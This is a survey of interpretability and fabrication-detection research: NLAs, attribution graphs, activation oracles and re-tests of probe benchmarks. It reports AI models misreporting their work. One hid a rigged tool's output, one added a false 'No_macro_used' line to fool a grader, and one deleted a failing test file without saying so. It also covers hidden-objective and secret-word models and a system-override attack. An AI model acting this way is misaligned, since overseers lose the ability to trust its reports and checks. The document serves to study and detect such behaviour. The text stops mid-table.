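An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and, through these links, one particular output. Researchers estimate each link much as Marks and colleagues estimated a feature's effect on a classifier, but here the gradient measures how much one feature raises the strength of another. They discard the weak links and follow the strong ones from the prompt's words to the token the model produced.

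A graph explains one token in one prompt, and the same behaviour may have a different cause in other prompts. Its links are estimates, and it omits any part of the activations that the features don't capture. Researchers therefore often check a graph by changing some of its features and seeing whether the output changes as expected, as they did with the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Turning an activation into text

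Someone still has to label the features in a graph and interpret the links. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which writes a description of a model's activations directly. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study.

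The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The researchers replace one token's embedding in this prompt with the activation they want to interpret, and the verbaliser generates a few short passages. The reconstructor is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from, with a small trained conversion step at the end. It uses only the verbaliser's passages to estimate the original activation.

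Training tries to minimise the average reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / L₀

where L₀ is the error from always answering with the average activation. If L₀ is 0.60 and L is 0.18, the FVE is 0.70. Perfect reconstruction would give 1.

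Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbaliser has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model might be using to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

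The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its original style. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The finished NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their passages. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests for a private code by replacing the reconstructor with an independently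 trained one, which couldn't use a code it had never learned.

### Failures that the output revealed

In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so the user would wrongly conclude that the tool had returned 491.

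The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used this stored answer instead of the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not planned to deceive.

An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the "91" features influenced it more. The graph is better evidence than the descriptions alone because it estimates causal effects. A direct test would be to switch off the "91" features and see whether the model then reported 492. The published explanation relies on the graph's estimates, not on such a test.

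The second case concerns early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, even before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt. When the auditors changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They found the same pattern in five conversations that ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

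The auditors suspected that some fine-tuning examples had foreign prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. In these examples, any trace of the original language in the translated prompt would help to predict the language of the response. The behaviour is therefore a plausible case of a shortcut that a commercial model learned by accident. The "champagne" test shows only that the model did not need the word "vodka". Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test whether they caused the behaviour, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not describe such an experiment.

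Opus 4.6 also sometimes repeatedly gave a wrong answer even though its written calculations kept reaching the right one. In one case, it kept answering 48 when its calculations gave 24. The auditors already suspected that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer from its training data, and the NLA helped them trace the behaviour to that source.

A careful reader could notice all three failures without access to activations, so the NLA's contribution was to suggest causes, which may have been fairly easy to guess. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models whose training had ended before the NLA paper appeared, and asked for five hypotheses. The models' first hypothesis matched the published cause in all 20 attempts for the tool call, 16 of 20 for the repeated wrong answer and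 12 of 20 for the language switch. One of the first three hypotheses matched in 16 of the language-switch attempts.

Three of the four researchers behind this test also worked on the NLA paper, so they had no obvious reason to understate its results. But they knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right. In the language case, the early mentions of Russian gave the auditors a reason to search the training data for a specific fault.

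### Reasons missing from the text

In other cases, the model's text did not give the reason for its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd number. This comparison shows that the line caused the even answers, so the auditors didn't need to examine the model's activations to find the cause.

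The NLA descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward and that the request might be a test. The first of these could simply repeat the prompt. To find out whether the described information affected the answer, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and passed both versions to the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference:

v = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

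h → h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where α sets the strength. They made this change at a single token, the one that closed the line of code. The model gave more odd numbers than it did with a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the vector probably did not work just by making them more likely to appear.

This is the best causal evidence in the NLA case studies, but the behaviour was fragile. Changing the size of the reward could greatly change how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers had trouble reproducing the experiment through the interface that Anthropic's customers use.

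The evidence is weaker for a case in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing. During training, the model was told to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True", which had no function, at the top of its script. NLA descriptions of the line's tokens included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and referred to a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned.

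Anyone who read the whole script could see that the line was false. The descriptions add a motive, but a human reader would probably suspect the same motive from the script alone. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it might infer more than the activation contains. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected the script.

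Anthropic also did not run a causal test in a similar case from the same system card. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its final report. Descriptions at about 10% of the tokens referred to grading, though the system prompt had already said that most of the reward came from making the tests pass. Sparse features showed signs of rule-breaking but none of reasoning about a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the descriptions because they mentioned grading so often, and suspected that its sparse autoencoder had not learned the relevant feature.

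An attribution graph gave clearer evidence for an arithmetic problem in the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, so the answer was 5 × 0.8 = 4. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.

The graph shows that the 0.8 came from the user's answer, although the written steps look like an ordinary calculation. The model worked backward from the user's 4, using the coming multiplication by 5 to find the value that would produce it. When the researchers changed features involved in these steps, the model wrote a different value for the cosine. Experiments with planted hints can show that a hint changed the final answer. Here the graph also showed where the hint entered the written steps, but only for a single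 prompt.

### Fabrications in the descriptions

NLA descriptions themselves contain fabrications. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description for a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the couplet. A description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

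Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check such claims against the text the model had been reading. Claims about the general theme were right much more often than claims about details. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. Many of the false claims were related to the subject of the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text and the model's behaviour.

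Anthropic's auditors therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that appear at several tokens. In a test on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This check is weak because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, which can lead the verbaliser to the same mistake. Another check is to delete a claim and see whether reconstruction gets worse. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but results for individual texts were too noisy to rely on.

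These checks were tested only on claims about the input, which a reader can compare with the original text. Auditors mostly want to know the model's reasons, but they have no text to check claims about them against. A description can also leave out something important. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. NLA descriptions of the tokens right next to this statement did not mention the suspicion.

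Steering gives some evidence that the descriptions capture information the model uses, but it often fails. When the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit", and the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line. The researchers edited a description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then steered the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The plan for the rhyme may be spread over several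 tokens, or matter most at a different layer.

### Accurate reconstruction from false text

Zhang and Turner tested whether accurate reconstruction requires true descriptions. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's released code. For one NLA, they changed the warm start by asking Claude to write false statements about each text. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the NLAs' claims were true.

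| Warm start | FVE at the end | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were false. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the passage about the final token matters most for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA with only this passage in its warm start, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful.

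Reinforcement learning removes some of what the model learns in the warm start. Zhang and Turner added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every warm-start description, and training removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 reinforcement learning steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False statements that vary with the text can help the reconstructor, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove them.

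The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the data in Anthropic's standard set-up. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes true claims far more often, despite an FVE of only 0.61. This is further evidence that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether an NLA's claims are true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, got similar results with three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more writing errors. This conflicts with the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for Claude, perhaps because the models and the ways of judging claims differed. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, a stricter test than counting only claims the text contradicts.

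They also tested the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models. In one task, a judge saw only an NLA's description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten options. The table compares the judge's accuracy with the share of the descriptions' claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Model | Right continuation chosen | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
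| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be mostly unsupported and still contain enough information to identify the text. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description offered several names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. All were wrong, but "Ellzell" resembles the end of "Grizzell" and could help a reconstructor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that reconstruction tests whether a sentence is sufficient to identify an activation, and a sentence can do this while wrongly describing what the activation does.

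The loss can also fail to reward useful information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose the activation is correctly described as horizontal, which leaves only the first two. The reconstructor must output a single vector of length 1. If it outputs (1, 0), its squared error is 0 or 4 with equal probability, which averages 2. Without the description, the same output has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description earns no reward even though it rules out half the possibilities.

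Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor do this. In all three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and produced fewer unsupported claims. For Gemma 3 12B, 60.8% of claims were unsupported, compared with 77.8% for an ordinary NLA trained by the same researchers. Most claims were still unsupported because the new loss does not reward truth either.

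### Predicting what a model will do

A description that identifies the cause of a behaviour should help someone predict when the behaviour will disappear. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on thousands of real prompts. One language model searched another model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt to find the cause. The researchers tested each edit on 30 new responses.

Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in which a function called randomNum took two numbers named "max" and "min". The function returned values from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' system renamed the numbers "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. The model had relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. In another case, an instruction to reply with "NO other text" caused a model to invent a file name for a tool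 to use. Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. In some runs, it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). None of the three tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma 3 27B, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 in all the settings tested, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same overall result.

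The tools sometimes helped the predictor, but they misled it about as often. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor still had to infer the cause, which it could often do from the conversation alone.

The predictor in this test was not allowed to change the prompt or the activations, because doing so would have revealed the answer. The results are therefore not evidence against patching, steering or the graph-and-intervention method used on the arithmetic problem. The test also covered only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing a prompt. For those behaviours, a complete automated investigation cost about two dollars and did not require an NLA.

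### Models trained to hide something

NLAs have done better on models that researchers trained to conceal something. In a blind audit, an automated auditor investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained this model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score responses during training, and then taught it to exploit those flaws. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because one document stated that reward models preferred this.

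The auditor succeeded if it found that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. The NLA had not been trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the model that had been. NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, so the choice of layer mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had revised the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from activations, which may have favoured the NLA.

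*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without using it. The test used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) made for the original models, before this training. The NLAs' descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Because the word was not in the text the models were processing, this is evidence against the objection that such tools only repeat that text. However, the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, might still have inferred the word from the hints.

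Karvonen and colleagues suggest why NLAs do better in these tests than on natural behaviour. Narrow training leaves a concept in the activations that does not appear in the conversation, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. A natural shortcut usually depends on something already in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". A description that mentions those names looks normal, even when the names caused the error.

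### Activation oracles and system cards

An activation oracle lets an auditor ask a specific question, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested, but the question can lead the oracle to a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could change their scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a fabricated, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

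Independent researchers have found similar problems. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination and vagueness among the main faults of current oracles. Their improved training made the oracles more convenient to use but only slightly more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an answer doesn't indicate how certain the oracle is, and cites a test on safety tasks in which about half the answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree, but an oracle can repeat a mistake, which is also a weakness of consistency checks on ordinary text. Oracles may also fail to report information that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines the blind spots that fine-tuned oracles have for particular concepts.

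AI companies use interpretability tools mainly where they have no other way to check the answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used them in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 to look for suspicions of being tested, reasoning about graders and negative emotions that the model had not expressed in its text. Most of the examples came with warnings about how far to trust them. In the earlier card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both a simple probe and judgements based on NLA descriptions to detect unspoken suspicions of being tested. The two methods agreed only weakly, and there was no independent record of which was right.

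## Re-testing the detectors: flawed benchmarks, new data and other models' text

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up a shortcut, as a film-review classifier can. If most of the fabricated answers in its training data come from one kind of task or share a writing style, the probe can score well by recognising the task or style. Kossen and colleagues suspected that one of their own probes did something similar. Several groups have since re-tested published detectors, and many of the high scores fell.

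### Wording that gives away the label

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) re-tested detectors using 22 methods, 12 open models and six datasets. They ran all 22 only on Llama 3.3 70B. On the other 11 models, which have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, they ran four methods on two of the datasets.

Four of the datasets pair a correct answer to each question with a fabricated one. According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, both answers appear in the prompt that the model reads, so a detector could pick up differences in wording that have nothing to do with what the model knows. To measure how much the wording reveals, they used a score that needs no access to the model. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight, and calculates the cosine similarity between the fabricated answer a and the reference answer b:

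cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Answers with the same words score 1, and answers with no words in common score 0. "It opened in 1889" and "It opened in 1925" share three of their four words, so they would score 0.75 if all words had equal weight.

This score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, whose answer pairs came from ChatGPT. The table compares it with some of the detectors on Llama 3.3 70B.

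| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, a logistic regression on the changes in activations between four upper layers. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions among ten sampled answers, and activation variance measures how much the activations differ across ten answers.

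The text score requires the reference answer, which no detector has in ordinary use. A score of 0.98 therefore shows that someone with both texts could recover the label, but not that any particular detector did so from the wording. SAPLMA apparently did not, since it scored only 0.54 on the same data.

More direct evidence comes from DRIFT, whose AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions. Most of its apparent success therefore depended on the prepared answers. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because other tables in the paper give DRIFT's HaluEval score as 0.91 and 0.64.

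The results are less lopsided on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where SAPLMA beat the text score by 0.06. Activation variance scored 0.27, far below chance, which means the wrong answers varied less than the right ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to myths that models repeat with confidence, the same kind of error that consistency checks miss.

### Who wrote the answers?

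Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their conclusions on HaluBench and RAGTruth, which they describe as "live-generated", meaning that a model answered freely and a judge then labelled the answer. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models and reached 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B. These scores would be good evidence that a model's activations reveal its own fabrications if each model had written the answers itself.

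The paper gives several reasons to doubt that they did. It lists a single set of 250 passes and 250 failures for HaluBench, although 12 models answering the same questions would make different mistakes. One method that supposedly works only when the prompt contains prepared answers still has a HaluBench score (0.97). The text score is 0.77 in the main table but about 0.50 in a diagram, and 0.50 is the expected score if the wording revealed nothing.

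The 12 models may therefore all have been given the same stored answers, which the paper does not attribute to any particular model. That would also explain why size mattered so little, with DRIFT scoring 0.90 on both the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5 72B. A score of 0.91 would still show that a probe can tell good answers from bad ones on this dataset, but the probed model would not have written those answers.

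The origin of the RAGTruth answers is clearer. Given source material, models answered questions, summarised text or turned structured data into prose. Human annotators then marked every passage that the source did not support. *Grounding Probes* names the six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. All date from 2023, and none is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*.

The human labels therefore belong to text that Llama 3.3 70B did not write. Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not make clear whether they had Llama read the stored answers or write new ones. If Llama read the stored answers, they did not test live generation. If it wrote new answers and they kept the old labels, the labels did not match the new text, and scores near 0.5 were almost inevitable.

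They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call the benchmark unsolved. But their table gives 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for a method called PRISM, both outside that range. The supervised probes did score close to 0.5, but other researchers have done much better on the same dataset.

### Guessing from the type of task

Differences between tasks also explain some of those better scores. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that models fabricate much more often in RAGTruth's data-to-text task than in the other two. They built a detector that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else.

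Suppose there are 100 answers from each task, with fabrications in 82 of the data-to-text answers, 35 of the question-answering ones and 34 of the summaries. These rates are close to those in the researchers' test set. The rule catches 82 of the 151 fabricated answers (54%) and wrongly flags 18 of the 149 sound ones (12%). For a detector that only says yes or no, AUROC is

(1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2

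which here is (1 + 0.54 − 0.12) / 2, or 0.71. Dubanowska and colleagues measured the same figure on Llama 2 7B's answers. SAPLMA scored 0.70 and a semantic entropy probe 0.71. The best published method, ReDeEP, scored 0.73 to 0.75. ReDeEP measures how much the model attends to the source and how strongly its MLPs change its predictions.

Within single tasks, where the rule is useless, ReDeEP's token-based version scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. Data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, so a probe can easily learn to recognise the task. Logistic regression on Llama's last layer identified these prompts perfectly. The overall score is therefore weak evidence that ReDeEP detects fabrications, although this does not prove that it used the format.

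The next table sets the RAGTruth results side by side.

| Detector | All tasks together | Within single tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every data-to-text answer | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA and DRIFT on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46–0.47 | – |
| Logistic regression on Llama 2 7B, reading its own answers | 0.80 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B, reading six models' answers | 0.89 | 0.84–0.88 |

The last row comes from *Grounding Probes*, and the row above it from Dubanowska and colleagues. Both studies found a signal within individual tasks, so activation-based detection is possible on RAGTruth.

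Apart from a possible mismatch between answers and labels, several differences could explain the much lower scores in *PARALLAX*. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on about 400 answers, while *Grounding Probes* used 15,090. DRIFT turns each answer into 49,164 numbers, which is a lot to fit with 400 examples. But too little data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the probes in *Grounding Probes* still scored between 0.73 and 0.80 with 5,000 examples.

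The higher scores also have weaknesses. In *Grounding Probes*, the share of answers with a fabrication ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B, so a probe could raise its score just by recognising Mistral's style. The average AUROC falls from 0.89 to 0.86 when it is measured separately for each model's answers. Length is another possible shortcut. Ranking answers by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.66, but the probe's score dropped by only 0.013 when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

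### New datasets, languages and attacks

A shortcut that works on one dataset should fail on another where the cue no longer predicts the label. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on answers to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. All five methods, including plain logistic regression, scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Logistic regression scored similarly, between 0.45 and 0.56, when trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another.

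ReDeEP does not train a classifier on labels, but someone still has to choose its settings. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with those chosen for RAGTruth. A method can therefore depend on labelled data from the dataset it is applied to, even if its designers call it unsupervised.

Some probes do transfer to a new dataset. The probes in *Grounding Probes*, trained only on RAGTruth, scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question-answering part, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. They could not have learned peculiarities specific to HaluEval, but a cue common to both datasets might still have helped. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, for example, answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.71.

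Changing the language also has mixed effects. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) had six models answer 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic, and used GPT-4o to label the answers. They trained a small neural network on token probabilities and on measures of how activations and attention change from layer to layer. The table shows the network's AUROC on Arabic answers.

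| Model | Detector trained on Arabic | Detector trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Allam and Silma were designed mainly for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on a more balanced mix of languages represent fabrications more similarly across languages. This cannot be the full explanation, because detectors for Aya, a multilingual model, transferred poorly in the opposite direction, from Arabic to English. On Aya's English answers, a detector trained on English answers scored 0.83, but one trained on Arabic answers scored only 0.57.

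The English-to-Arabic figures may also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers used the unlabelled test answers to rescale the features separately for each language. A developer checking one answer at a time would first have to collect a batch of answers in the new language.

They also trained detectors on one Arabic dataset and tested them on another. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA scored 0.72 on HalluScore, compared with 0.57 for one trained on HalluScore itself. But Phi-4-mini got nearly all the HalluScore questions wrong. Its F1 score implies that only about nine of the 206 test answers were right, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

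An attacker can change the data deliberately. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) studied models that use software tools for tasks such as banking or travel. They trained probes on normal sessions to predict whether the model's next tool call would be wrong, then tested them on new tasks during three kinds of attack.

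On Qwen2.5 14B, the probe scored 0.70 in normal sessions and about the same or slightly better under two of the attacks. Under the third, called system override, its score fell to 0.43, so it tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. The entropy of the tool call's tokens, which requires no training, scored 0.76 under the same attack.

This was the only combination of model and condition in which the probe was significantly worse than the output-based scores after correction for the number of comparisons. The probe's scores fell less on the smaller Qwen model and a 9-billion-parameter GLM model. The probes were also weak from the start, perhaps because they read only the last layer, before the tool call began. A wrong tool call is also not necessarily a fabrication. The result is a reason for caution about relying on a probe under attack, but a better probe might have withstood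 the attack.

### Control tasks

Some probes fail on new data because they have memorised their training examples. In the strongest case from *Grounding Probes*, a probe that used Qwen2.5 14B's full activations had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training answers but 0.80 on new ones. Compressing each activation to 512 numbers, or penalising large weights more heavily, removed most of this gap.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The researcher assigns labels that are meaningless but consistent. For instance, they might randomly label each surname "fabricated" or "sound" and use the same label for that surname throughout the training and test examples. A probe can predict them only by memorising each surname's label.

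A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe is right on 90% of the real labels and 85% of the random ones, while a simpler probe is right on 85% and 55%. The first is more accurate on the real labels, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 30 for the simpler probe. The simpler probe's success is better evidence of what the activations contain.

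In a different check, Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the labels of individual test answers 30 times and got an average AUROC of about 0.50, as expected if the scoring procedure is sound. But a detector that relied entirely on wording would also average about 0.50, because shuffling removes the link between wording and labels too.

Detecting a shortcut in the text requires a baseline that can use the text but lacks the knowledge the probe is supposed to detect. This baseline can be a rule based on length or task, or a probe on a copy of the model with random weights, like the one in Wang's pilot on financial questions. Only the part of a real probe's score above the random-weights baseline can come from what the model learned in training.

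### Whose knowledge does a probe read?

When a probe on a model's activations detects that model's fabrications, it may be using information available only to the model that wrote the text, such as a trace of a failed attempt to recall a fact. If so, it would follow that the model "knows" it is inventing. To test whether the probe uses such information, researchers can give the finished text to an observer model, which did not write it, and train a probe on the observer's activations instead.

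Probes on observer models, which read text written by another model, do surprisingly well. When Obeso and colleagues applied their probes to other models' text, AUROC fell by only about 0.02 to 0.04. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 observers with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The probes detected statements that a given source did not support, beating the baselines by 5 to 27 points.

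In *Grounding Probes*, an observer model reads another model's answer, along with the source and question, in a single pass without generating text. The probe averages the observer's activations over all the answer's tokens at a middle layer. Its AUROC was 0.88 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer and 0.89 with the 14B version. With the 14B observer, it scored 0.81 on GPT-4's answers and 0.92 on Llama 2 13B's. Outsiders can't access GPT-4's activations, so they can only apply a probe to its text through an observer.

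The training data included answers from all six models, so the probe might have learned patterns specific to each one. The researchers therefore left one model out of the training data at a time. Because every source text in RAGTruth has an answer from each of the six models, they also kept the test source texts out of training. Leaving out a model changed the AUROC by −0.003 on average and never lowered it by more than about 0.02.

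These observer models had no access to the activations of the model that wrote the text, so whatever they detected was in the text or in its relation to the source. This is unsurprising for RAGTruth, because its labels depend only on whether the source supports the answer, which any competent reader can check. The probe's success shows that the observer represents this relation while reading, but does not show what the original model represented when it generated the answer.

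The long answers in Obeso and colleagues' study came without a source, so the observer model must have detected fabrications without comparing the answers to one. It may have used unfamiliarity as a cue, since models trained on similar web pages probably lack many of the same obscure facts, and an invented name may look as unfamiliar to one model as to another. It may also have used style, since fabricated passages may, for example, be vaguer. If unfamiliarity is the main cue, an observer that knows less than the model that wrote the text should wrongly flag facts that are true but obscure.

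Neither explanation rules out a signal that only the writer has. The loss of 0.02 to 0.04 could reflect such a signal, or just the difference between the probe's training and test text. *Grounding Probes* cannot separate these possibilities because it reports no results for a probe on a writer's own activations.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) directly compared two ways to detect the first token of each fabrication in Mistral 7B's RAGTruth answers. One used Mistral's own activations, and the other used those of SmolLM2, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. Because such tokens are rare, the researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Random guessing would score 0.005.

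| Classifier on the activations | Mistral reading its own text | SmolLM2 reading Mistral's text |
|---|---|---|
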